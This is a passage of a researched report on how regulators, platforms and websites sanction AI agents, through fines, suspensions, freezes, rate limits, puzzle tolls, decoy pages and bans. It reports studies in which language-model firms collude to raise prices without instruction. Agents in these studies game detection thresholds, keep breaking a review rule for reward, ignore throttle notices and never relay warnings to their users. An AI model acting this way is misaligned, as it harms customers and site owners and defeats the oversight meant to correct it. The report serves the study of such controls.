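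The design repeats an experiment by Lin et al. (2024), who set α at 100 and β at 2, so every two extra units lower the price by $1. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50. The other has the opposite costs, and neither can make more than 100 units a round. If the firms compete, they settle at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own output alone. Each firm then makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the total output of each product drops to 60 units, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800.

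Lin et al. found that firms run by language models reached this division without any instruction to collude. In the newer experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the firms also can't exchange messages. They see up to 30 past rounds, keep written notes on their plans and have instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each firm runs on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and is paired with a firm using the same model or a different one.

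### From warning to suspension

The experiment compared three regimes. In one, the firms faced no rules. In another, their instructions prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and said that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, which had enforcement, a detector checked the public market data every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in step. A second program, the controller, then applied sanctions, but only those listed in a published rule file.

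A firm starts as Active. When the detector finds evidence of collusion, the firm moves to Warning, which costs nothing and expires after a set number of rounds. If the evidence persists, the firm moves to Fined. The fine starts at 35% of the firm's profit for the round and rises to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. In the last state, Suspended, the firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

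A fined firm earns a credit for every two clean rounds in a row and can use a credit to lower its fine by one level. It can hold at most three credits, and unused ones decay. It gets no relief unless the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, is 0.65 or lower. An even split between two firms scores 0.5, a split of about 77 to 23 scores 0.65, and full control of a product by one firm scores 1. A suspended firm returns to Active when its time is up. Because it produces nothing while suspended, it can't demonstrate better behaviour, so the harshest sanction ends without any evidence that the firm has changed.

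*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts such measures by how far they shut an agent out. Soft exclusion lets an agent keep working but keeps it away from valuable transactions, for example by placing it in a pool of agents on probation. Hard exclusion removes it for a fixed time, and permanent debarment removes it for good. The Cournot ladder contains only hard exclusion. A Warning brings closer scrutiny, as soft exclusion would, but does not restrict the firm's output. No number of violations leads to a permanent ban.

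The ladder has no throttling step either, and an output cap would be a poor remedy here. Colluding firms already produce too little, so a cap would raise prices further unless the rival produced more.

The regulator kept firms fairly well informed about its sanctions. Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, the conduct being monitored, the steps to recovery and the other firm's status. A firm under review could see when the review would end, and a fined firm could see its current rate. But the notices were not always accurate. In round 25, one firm run by GPT-5 Mini received a notice of ongoing penalties at 100% of profit, although it had last been fined in round 11.

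### What the sanctions achieved

Each regime had 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded every run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), according to how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. A complete division of the market falls in tier 4.

| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
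| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six model pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

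Suspension did little directly to reduce collusion. Over the 90 runs with enforcement, the regulator issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 suspension requests because the firm had not colluded for enough rounds in a row. Suspensions therefore occurred in at most 12 runs, while there were 40 fewer severely collusive runs than with no rules (5 instead of 45).

The threat of suspension may still have mattered, since the notices mentioned it, but no test separates its effect from that of the fines. Before the main experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the prominence of the fines, the timing and number of credits, and the persistence of fine levels, but did not vary suspension.

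The fines alone could have been enough to deter collusion. Even at the lowest rate, a firm earning $1,800 loses $630, more than the $356 it gains each round by dividing the market. By the usual deterrence condition, colluding for another round becomes unprofitable once the chance of a fine reaches about 56% at the lowest rate, or 20% at the top rate.

The size of the fine may help explain a weaker result in a similar market. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), firms set prices instead of quantities, and a language model acting as a warden fined them. The firms' profits started 44% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level and fell only to 39% with the fines, a change well within the margin of error. The fines were usually a few percent of profit. The firms also ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters, which may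 respond less sensibly to penalties, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the fine's size.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, obtained a larger effect with a penalty that grew as overcharging persisted. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, firms whose instructions stressed profitability started at 0.57. A warning about monitoring lowered this to 0.24, and the penalty lowered it to 0.08. Each condition had only seven runs.

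Garra's firms saw their reduced profits but not the rule behind them, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. An undisclosed penalty can therefore change an agent's behavior if the agent adjusts its actions to its earnings and the penalty closely follows the harm. An agent can learn much less from a sanction disguised as random page errors.

The collusion tier in the Cournot experiment can also miss firms that hold back output without dividing the market. If each firm made 30 units of each product, both prices would be $70, as high as under a complete division, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than it would by competing. But the run would fall in tier 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The detector has a separate signal for firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, but that signal doesn't affect the tier. Some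 of the improvement may therefore come from firms that learned to diversify while still holding back output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

### When only one firm is left

Suspending one of two firms turns the other into a monopolist. The table gives the outcome per round under Lin et al.'s costs and demand, assuming the remaining firm maximises its profit. The customers' gain is the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

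| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $63.33 | $63.33 | $1,444 | $1,444 | $2,689 |
| Divided market | $70.00 | $70.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Firm 2 suspended | $72.50 | $77.50 | $3,025 | $0 | $1,263 |

Customers are worse off during the suspension than they were under collusion, losing about $2,690 over five rounds. If the suspension restores competition, they make up that loss in a little over three rounds; otherwise, they don't recover it. Suspending both firms at once would leave customers with nothing to buy.

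A fine at the top rate avoids this problem. It takes a firm's whole profit for the round, as a suspension does, but the firm keeps producing. A suspension also gives the rival a windfall, so each firm has a motive to get the other suspended. Unlike the agents that made false accusations in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the firms here can't file reports, so they would have to fool the detector.

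Suspension can interfere with the regulator's measurements. When one firm is suspended, the other has 100% of the market for both products, and the index rises to 1. Under a literal reading of the rules, the remaining firm can't earn relief from its fines during those rounds, however it behaves.

Garra tested the opposite change by adding a seller. The newcomer chose its prices at random around the old competitive level and did not try to undercut anyone. Even so, the two original firms cut their average price from 1.73 to 1.33, a larger fall than the penalty achieved. A third seller takes some customers whatever the others do, so part of the fall is due to ordinary competition rather than a breakdown of collusion. The result still suggests that the number of active sellers can matter more than the penalties on them. On a platform with thousands of agents, losing one would hardly affect prices.

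Economists have studied the same problem in public procurement, where governments and development banks bar companies for months or years. Auriol and Soreide's *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* finds that the threat of exclusion deters corruption if firms face some risk of detection and value future contracts. But carrying out the threat leaves fewer suppliers and makes collusion among them easier.

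Unlike the Cournot study, *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, 2021) separates exclusion from fines, in an experiment with people. Participants in each group of four competed to supply a contract at the lowest price. Two bidders in each group had low costs and could agree to rig the auction. The experimenters detected half of these agreements and punished both members with a suspension of three or six rounds, or with a fine. They set the fine at 24 points to match the three-round suspension, in which bidders lost about 8 points per round.

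| Penalty | Low-cost bidders choosing to collude | Rounds with a bid-rigging agreement | Rounds under suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% | – |
| Three-round suspension | 58% | 41% | 27% |
| Fine of equal cost | 48% | 26% | – |
| Six-round suspension | 23% | 4% | 7% |

The fine and the three-round suspension did not differ significantly in how much collusion they prevented. The size of the loss seems to have mattered more for deterrence than its form. The form still affected the market, because under the suspension the two remaining bidders raised their bids and the contract went less often to the bidder with the lowest cost.

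Doubling the suspension reduced the time bidders spent suspended by three quarters, because far fewer of them colluded. A longer suspension can therefore be gentler overall than a shorter one. But this result depends on conditions that many platforms lack. The participants knew the penalty in advance, and the experimenters never punished an innocent bidder. If agents can't anticipate the penalty, or the detector often makes mistakes, a longer suspension would cause larger losses and deter little additional misconduct.

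### Whether a suspended agent comes back changed

Even a well-timed suspension achieves little if the agent resumes the same behaviour afterwards. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested how long two agents keep breaking a rule together once this has become a habit. The agents checked each other's programming work and were allowed to accept it only after seeing a complete log. The logs were too long to send, but accepting the work usually earned a reward, so the agents learned to accept it based on a summary. Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and resumed them under different conditions.

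After a notice that the rewards had ended, the pairs still broke the rule together in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. A points penalty without an explanation had no significant effect. When the penalty came with a message naming the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, compared with 83% without a penalty, but the rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed above 80%.

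Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every history. When only one agent was replaced with a newcomer running on the same model and the rewards continued, the pair was breaking the rule together within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek.

Cahyono did not test a pause, but these results give little reason to expect that waiting alone would change an agent. The firms in the Cournot experiment see up to 30 past rounds and keep their written plans, so after a five-round suspension a firm would still see most of the profitable rounds of market division. The same memory could help the firm learn from the suspension, provided the notices link it to the market division.

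A platform could also clear the agent's memory before readmitting it. The sanctions Idowu and colleagues propose include taking away an agent's access to shared memory, tools or communication channels. Clearing the memory would remove the bad habit along with everything useful the agent had learned, and few platforms control the memory of an agent that runs on its operator's computers.

Repairing the cause worked faster than any penalty in Cahyono's tests. Once the agents could send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty. This supports suspending a faulty agent until its operator has fixed the problem, rather than until a fixed date.

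### Freezing harmful traders

SWARM, a simulator that Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, makes much heavier use of temporary suspension. Its agents propose trades to one another, and each trade gets a score *s* between −1 and 1. Progress on the task makes up 40% of the score. The amount of rework, the number of failed checks and the partner's engagement make up 20% each. The simulator converts the score into an estimated probability that the trade was beneficial:

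*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*s*)).

A score of 0.5, for example, gives a probability of 73%. Toxicity is the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted trades. The formula keeps toxicity between 0.12 and 0.88, so a market with a toxicity of 0.30 is closer to the lowest possible value than it may seem.

Welfare is the total of the agents' payoffs. In the market where Aiersilan and Savitt varied the freeze, a beneficial trade adds 2.5 units to the two traders' combined payoff and a harmful one subtracts 1.5. A harmful trade also does 3 units of damage to others, which lowers welfare only if the rules deduct it from the traders' payoffs.

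The "circuit breaker" freezes an agent for a set time when its running toxicity exceeds a threshold or it has accumulated too many violations. The market had a trading tax, random audits, three honest agents, two opportunistic agents, one deceptive agent and one adversarial agent that tried to do harm. The experiment included five runs at each threshold.

| Freeze threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
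|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

The results were identical at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.65. Tightening the threshold further to 0.35 lowered toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. At 0.20, toxicity was higher and welfare was lower than at 0.35.

The most likely reason is that the strictest setting also froze honest agents. Aiersilan and Savitt report an average *p* of 0.742 for honest agents, which corresponds to a toxicity of about 0.26, well below 0.35 but above 0.20. This figure is only a rough guide, because the value they report for adversarial agents in the same table is lower than the formula allows, but it fits the pattern. A threshold below the normal score of honest agents constantly produces false positives, and freezing those agents removes the best trades from the average.

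The drop in welfare at 0.35 looks less serious if damage to others is counted. At the average toxicity for that threshold, a trade creates about 1.30 units for the traders and does 0.90 units of expected damage to others, for a net gain of 0.40. At 0.65, the figures are 1.19 and 0.98, for a net gain of 0.21. Ignoring taxes and other charges, the stricter threshold produces a larger total net gain if it allows at least 53% as many trades as the looser one. That seems likely, because welfare in the stricter market is 74% of welfare in the looser one.

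Toxicity also measures harm per trade, so it misses one benefit of freezing agents. If a freeze halves the number of trades and the rest are just as risky, total harm falls by half while toxicity stays the same.

Aiersilan and Savitt reach a more negative conclusion about strict rules, which they say reduced welfare by 40% without improving safety. They compare the market at 0.35 with an unregulated one that also had a toxicity of 0.300. But the unregulated market had no adversarial agent, one fewer opportunistic agent and different payoffs. The rules may well have kept toxicity from rising despite worse participants.

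### Agents that cannot be deterred

SWARM's agents follow scripts, and most of them do the same thing whatever the penalty. In one test, Aiersilan and Savitt charged traders for the damage they did to others, raising the share charged from none to all. Welfare fell from 262 to −67.5, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. In a companion simulation where agents adapted their standards for accepting trades, toxicity fell by 34%.

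The freeze results therefore measure containment. A freeze in SWARM can reduce harm only by keeping an agent out of the market, because agents that are still trading don't become more careful. A Cournot firm can read a warning and change its output in the next round, so the fall in collusion there includes deterrence. This difference means the two sets of results can't be used to compare fines directly with suspension. Learning agents might behave better than the SWARM results suggest in order to avoid a freeze, or they might behave worse by finding ways around it.

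Scripted agents called "threshold dancers" illustrate how agents might avoid suspension by adjusting their behaviour to stay just within the limit. In a market with three of them, two honest agents and three cautious ones, welfare reached 354.8, the highest in any scenario, but toxicity rose to 0.353 and every run failed the study's overall criteria. Aiersilan and Savitt describe the dancers as operating just under a limit of 0.35, but the limit in that scenario was 0.80. The experiment therefore mostly shows what agents can do under a very loose limit, and doesn't test whether a strict one would have contained them.

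An agent can stay within a strict limit on its average and still do serious harm. With a threshold of 0.35, about 30% of its trades could be as harmful as the score allows if the rest were perfect, and with a threshold of 0.80, 89% could be. Ye and Steinhardt tested an escalating penalty for false reports that narrows a similar loophole, because the number of lies an agent can offset with honest reports grows only with the square root of its total reports.

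Throttling would make it less rewarding for an agent to stay just under a freeze threshold. Suppose a platform normally allows 100 trades a day and reduces this in proportion to an agent's toxicity. An agent at 0.79 could make 21 trades, whereas a freeze threshold of 0.80 would let it make all 100. But an honest agent at 0.26 would lose 26 trades a day despite doing nothing wrong. The platform could avoid most of that loss by reducing trades only for agents above the normal range for honest agents.

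### When the freezes stop all trade

In another SWARM scenario, half of the eight agents were honest and half adversarial, with a freeze threshold of 0.60. The adversarial agents caused harm early, the safety mechanisms locked agents out, and trade then stopped for the rest of the run. Welfare ended at 110.1, compared with 181.4 in the unregulated market. Average toxicity, at 0.308, appeared almost normal only because the average excludes periods without trades.

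Four honest agents should have been able to trade with one another once the others were gone. Aiersilan and Savitt don't explain in detail why they didn't, but the design of the freeze may be the reason. A frozen agent makes no trades, so it can't improve its running score. If it returns with the same score or the same count of violations, the platform may immediately freeze it again, which would make a temporary suspension permanent in practice.

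The platform could prevent this by giving returning agents a fresh score or by letting old violations expire, as warnings do in the Cournot market, but malicious agents would benefit too. Two of the adversarial agents in this scenario were scripted to behave well briefly after a freeze to repair their score, then resume doing harm. If each harmful period led to a four-period freeze and then a clean start, such an agent would still be active a fifth of the time.

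## Websites and automated visitors: requests, rate limits, tolls and blocks

The regulators in the simulated markets could identify each agent and stop any of them. A website's operator often knows only a visitor's network address and the name its program gives, and many visitors have no account to suspend. The operator can ask such visitors to slow down or stay away, refuse requests above a limit, charge for entry, or try to block them.

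### Requests in robots.txt

A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads pages. Since 1994, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made this convention an Internet standard. The rules in the file can apply to one named crawler or to all crawlers, and can cover part of a site or all of it. But they are only requests, "not a form of access authorization", and the server still delivers a page to any crawler that tries to download it.

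Many sites add a crawl-delay line to robots.txt, although the standard does not define one. The line gives the number of seconds a crawler should wait between pages. A delay of 30 seconds works like a token bucket that holds a single token. It allows about 2,880 pages a day, so copying a 10,000-page site takes three and a half days. A site can therefore use robots.txt to request either throttling or exclusion.

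Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested requests to slow down and requests to stay out on a busy university website. They used four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions, the second requested a 30-second delay between visits, the third left only one section open, and the last closed the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the single open section and 26% with the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to follow stricter rules.

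These averages are hard to compare. Many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, so the request accounts for only part of the 62%. Kim and colleagues also measured the gaps separately for each network address, so a crawler that waits 30 seconds on each of ten addresses gets a perfect score even though it loads a page every three seconds on average. Under the full ban, a bot's score was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the one file it was still allowed to read. The average was weighted by requests, so bots that obeyed counted for little because they made few.

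The scores of individual bots show a different pattern. A score of 1 means full compliance.

| Bot | Operator | 30-second delay | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0.40 | 0.03 |

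Kim and colleagues list compliance scores for 28 bots. Under a full ban in robots.txt, 11 of them scored at least 0.92 and the other 17 scored below 0.38. All 11 followed the ban more closely than a request to slow down, perhaps because the standard defines only the ban. The operators of all 11 publicly promise to respect the file, but so do the operators of several low-scoring bots. Some of those low scores may come from impostors, since any program can identify itself as Applebot.

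A new rule also has no effect until the crawler reads the file again. Under the standard, crawlers should not rely on a copy more than 24 hours old. In the test of the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file. On other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week. Robots.txt is therefore a poor way to stop a crawler that is overloading a site right now.

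### Asking language-model agents to slow down

Most crawlers are conventional programs whose developers can build in a delay, whereas a language-model agent can read a notice and decide how to respond. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) designed a standard notice that a server shows to agents when they connect. It contains one of three instructions: deny (withdraw), throttle (continue cautiously at a limited rate) or warn (continue, but note the warning). It can also give a reason, a contact and an expiry date, so it can be an honest restriction in the sense used earlier. The notice cannot stop an agent that has valid credentials and ignores it.

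In the main test of these notices, five models had to log in to a server and check its free disk space. Each model had 20 trials per instruction, and only the instruction word changed between versions of the notice.

| Model | Withdrew after "deny" | Withdrew after "throttle" or "warn" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
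| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

Four of the five models withdrew in 66 of 80 deny trials, or 82.5%. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, usually failed to register the notice. It saw a deny notice in only three trials and didn't withdraw in any of them. No agent withdrew in the 176 throttle and warn trials, a count that includes only the 16 Llama trials in which it saw the notice. The agents could tell a ban from a milder sanction, which is useful for a site that wants to slow visitors down without driving them away.

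The throttle notice didn't slow the agents down. No agent said it would pace itself, and each model ran about as many commands as it did without a notice. One likely reason is that a language model can't track its own request rate. It writes a command, receives the result and writes the next one. The time between commands depends on the software around the model, which can't measure that time unless the software supplies timestamps. The model may also have no way to wait. The notice format had no field for a rate, so even an agent trying to comply couldn't tell whether the limit was one command a second or one an hour. Crawl-delay avoids this problem by giving a number.

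The task was also a weak test of throttling. Checking disk space takes one command, and Gemini ran exactly one in 19 of 20 trials, both with the throttle notice and without any notice. An agent cannot spread a single command over time. A better test would need a job with hundreds of requests, a stated rate, a clock and a way to wait. Models that ignored this notice might do well on that test, particularly newer ones.

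The warn notice also failed, because no agent passed it on to its user in 100 trials. If agents don't pass on throttle notices either, the operator, who controls the software that sets the request rate, will not know to lower it. Site owners who want to slow an agent may therefore need to contact the operator directly or enforce the limit themselves.

### Refusals with and without an end time

A server can enforce a limit by counting requests and refusing the excess. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined code 429, "Too Many Requests", for this purpose in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and crawlers use to fetch pages. The response should explain the problem and may include a Retry-After line that gives the waiting time, which is 3,600 seconds in their example. A 429 with Retry-After is an announced cooldown. Because the server counts the requests, an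 agent can comply just by waiting, without tracking its own rate.

Code 403, "Forbidden", means the server understood the request and refuses to fulfil it. The response has no standard field for when the refusal will end and often comes without a reason, so the agent's operator may not be able to tell whether the site has banned the agent, the page is private or a security filter has made a mistake.

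A stated waiting time also spares the server work, because a site has to answer even the requests it refuses. Suppose a site refuses an agent's requests for an hour. Software that obeys Retry-After sends nothing until the hour is over. Without a stated time, software that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it after each refusal sends 11 more requests during the hour, and software that retries every second sends about 3,600.

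The wrong code can also hurt the site. Google (2023) warned site owners not to use 403 or 404 ("Not Found") to slow down Googlebot, its search crawler. These codes don't reduce the crawl rate, and they cause Google to remove the pages from its search results. For emergencies lasting from a few hours to two days, Google recommends 429, 500 or 503, all of which slow its crawlers if they appear often enough. Because 500 and 503 normally indicate server trouble, a healthy site that uses them to slow a crawler gives a false signal, which it can avoid by returning 429 instead.

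Refusing access to robots.txt itself can backfire too. Koster and colleagues specify that if the server answers a request for that file with a code from 400 to 499, a crawler may visit any page on the site. If the code is from 500 to 599, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed. A site that returns 403 to every request from a troublesome crawler therefore also hides the rules meant to keep that crawler out. The block still protects the pages, but a crawler that gets around it has no written rules to follow. Sites can avoid this by leaving robots.txt readable even to crawlers they have blocked.

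Rate limits are easier to evade when the server counts by network address. With a limit of 100 pages an hour per address, a scraper with 500 addresses can download 50,000 pages an hour without exceeding any address's limit. The scraper uses all its identities at once and may never receive a penalty, unlike a sanctioned agent that returns under a new identity.

### Tolls paid in computation

A toll is harder to avoid with extra identities, because each one has to pay. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) proposed making language-model agents solve a word puzzle before they can enter a website. The toll is the tokens, or small pieces of text, that the model generates to solve the puzzle, at a cost to its operator.

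The puzzle is a list of clues from different subjects, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In one easy example, the clues are the ancient epic about the siege of Troy, the layering of social classes, the simplest straight figure in geometry, an immersive research method in anthropology, and the study of human society. The answers are Iliad, stratification, line, ethnography, and sociology, so the hidden word is "isles". Harder puzzles have more clues and longer words.

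A language model writes the puzzles in advance from randomly chosen words and subjects, using sample puzzles of known difficulty as a guide. Another model checks that each one can be solved, and the site stores the answer. When an agent arrives, the site picks a puzzle and compares the agent's reply with the stored word, which takes almost no computation. The site can also set several puzzles and require a minimum number of correct answers.

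Kumar and colleagues considered older challenges and found problems with each. AI models can now solve CAPTCHAs, the picture tests meant to tell people from programs, while agents that only handle text can't view them. Proof-of-work, which makes the visitor's computer do a long calculation, is easy for attackers with powerful graphics chips or networks of hijacked machines. Programming problems would require the site to run code written by strangers.

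The toll makes sense only if solving a puzzle takes much more computation than making one. In the case with the largest gap, o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to make a very difficult puzzle and DeepSeek R1 needed about 46,000 to solve it, a reported ratio of 9.2. The average ratio was 6.4 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 5.2 for other models.

The margin is fairly thin. If both sides pay the same price per token and the site uses each puzzle once, the site has to spend about $156 to impose $1,000 of costs on a scraper using reasoning models. An attacker could also request puzzles and abandon them, using up the site's supply for almost nothing. Reusing puzzles would save money, but scrapers could then collect the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that making puzzles still costs more than they would like and expect large companies to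 maintain the puzzle banks and offer them to others as a service.

In a test with real agents, those running on o3-mini and o3 passed the gate on every attempt, taking about two and a half to five minutes through a web page and 17 to 30 seconds through a direct software connection. Without AI help, 2 of 10 people passed from memory and 6 of 10 passed with internet access, taking about 11 minutes on average. Kumar and colleagues count the difficulty for people as an advantage, because scrapers can't cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles. But a gate that only delays agents would exclude many human visitors, so the site has to give people another way in, such as an ordinary login.

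A wait of 17 seconds does little to slow a scraper that can open many sessions at once, so most of the deterrence has to come from the tokens each solution uses. In one suggested design, a single solution gives the agent access for the rest of the session. A scraper could then load thousands of pages per solution unless the site also limits the number of pages per session.

Small honest agents have trouble getting in at all. The next table gives the share of puzzles each model solved. The last column gives the average number of attempts needed for one correct answer, assuming the site allows unlimited tries and each try is equally likely to succeed.

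| Model | Puzzles solved | Average attempts for one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61% | 1.6 |
| o3-mini | 57% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 7B | 7% | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4% | 25 |

If the site required three correct answers in a row, o3 would pass 23% of the time and Gemma less than once in 10,000 attempts. The requirement would in effect ban a volunteer whose agent runs on a laptop, while a company with a large model would typically have to retry only a few times.

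Easier puzzles might solve much of this problem. On a small set of sample puzzles, o3-mini used nearly as many tokens on each easy puzzle (about 6,250) as on each hard one (about 6,760). GPT-4o solved 75% of the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones. Kumar and colleagues did not report how the smallest models did on the easy set. Newer models may solve such puzzles with far fewer tokens, so any site using this toll would have to readjust it regularly.

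Unlike a sanction, a toll applies to every visitor, whether or not it has broken a rule. The site does not have to detect violations, but the toll burdens honest visitors. A site could instead require only agents that exceed a rate limit to solve a puzzle. An agent flagged by mistake could then regain access within minutes if its model was good enough to solve it.

### Decoy pages for suspected scrapers

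When a site tries to block a scraper, the scraper's operator usually notices and can try again from another address or under another name. Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for many websites, wanted to avoid this. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a tool that leads suspected scrapers into a set of AI-generated pages. Once a site owner switches it on, the tool adds links that human visitors can't see and shows them only to suspected AI scrapers. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation.

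The decoys waste a scraper's time and computing power. For a scraper with a fixed budget, they work as a hidden throttle. If six of every ten pages it downloads are decoys, it collects real content at 40% of its normal rate. Cloudflare gave no figures on how much scraping the tool prevents, but it reported that AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to its network.

The maze also helps Cloudflare find bots. Cloudflare argues that no real person would follow its links four levels deep, so it adds visitors that do to its list of known bad actors and uses the data to improve detection for all its customers. This is a sound test for automation but a weaker one for misconduct, because an honest agent that reads a page's underlying code may also follow a hidden link. Cloudflare tries to show the links only to suspected scrapers, so protecting honest agents depends on suspecting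 the right visitors. Its announcement gave no error rate.

A misidentified agent would have trouble recovering. The decoy pages load normally and contain plausible text, so neither the agent nor its operator has an obvious reason to complain. An agent researching a question for someone might present the decoys' irrelevant facts as content from the site. Because Cloudflare shares what it learns across its network, one mistake could also cause the agent trouble on other sites. If a crawler ignores robots.txt because of a bug, the decoys won't alert its operator to the problem.

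### Making rate limits the default

In *Towards an Agent-First Web* (June 2026), Bandara, Gore and colleagues argue that sites block too readily. They propose replacing the rule "block unless permitted" with "rate limit unless escalated". Sites would still block malicious behaviour, but would no longer block a visitor merely for being an agent.

The argument starts from the idea that an agent should have the same access as the person it acts for. The agent could read any page that is open without an account and use the person's subscriptions, but it could not copy a million pages for commercial resale, because the person may not do that either. Crawlers that collect training data for AI companies don't act for a particular reader, so they would need separate, negotiated terms.

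Sites currently struggle to tell these visitors apart. Bandara and colleagues propose that each request from an agent include a few standard lines stating what system it is, whom it represents, what it wants the page for and what rate class it belongs to. A cryptographic signature would make it harder to impersonate a known agent. Each publisher would then set its own limits, and could give anonymous personal agents a limited free allowance, give subscribers' agents the access their users have paid for, and charge training crawlers.

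This would be gentler on honest agents than blocking all agents, and a personal agent that reached its limit could regain access by waiting. But a signature proves only who sent a request, so a company could declare personal use and keep the text for training. The site would need audits, contracts or penalties for false declarations, and therefore a way to detect them. Bandara and colleagues did not test the proposal on working sites.

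Rate limits also don't fix the economic problem that Bandara and colleagues blame for much of the blocking. Publishers once let search crawlers in because search engines sent readers back. In mid-2025, according to Cloudflare figures they cite, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it referred to a site, OpenAI about 1,700 and Anthropic about 73,000. Halving a crawler's speed might halve the server load, but the publisher would still get almost no visitors. Cloudflare responded in July 2025 by blocking AI crawlers unless a site permitted them and by offering sites a way to charge per crawl. Unlike a puzzle that a crawler must solve, this fee pays the site for its content.

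### Shutting out agents as a class

In the autumn of 2026, many large companies moved instead toward excluding agents. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop and carry out other tasks on websites, in early September. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that on September 20, Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating its terms. eBay had already banned buying agents that lacked prior permission in February, according to Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*.

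Four banks followed in October, announcing or adopting the measures listed in National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

| Institution | Treatment of outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with a customer's password | Share balances and other data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Use Schwab's own assistant; controlled connections are in development |
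| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Share limited data through approved services |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk from November 24 | Use an agent, but the bank treats its transactions as authorised by the customer |

The banks' main security argument is that an agent using a customer's password looks just like the customer. It has all the customer's powers, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. Criminals might also impersonate a legitimate agent, or plant instructions on a web page that trick an agent into making a payment. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents", of which "there could be thousands".

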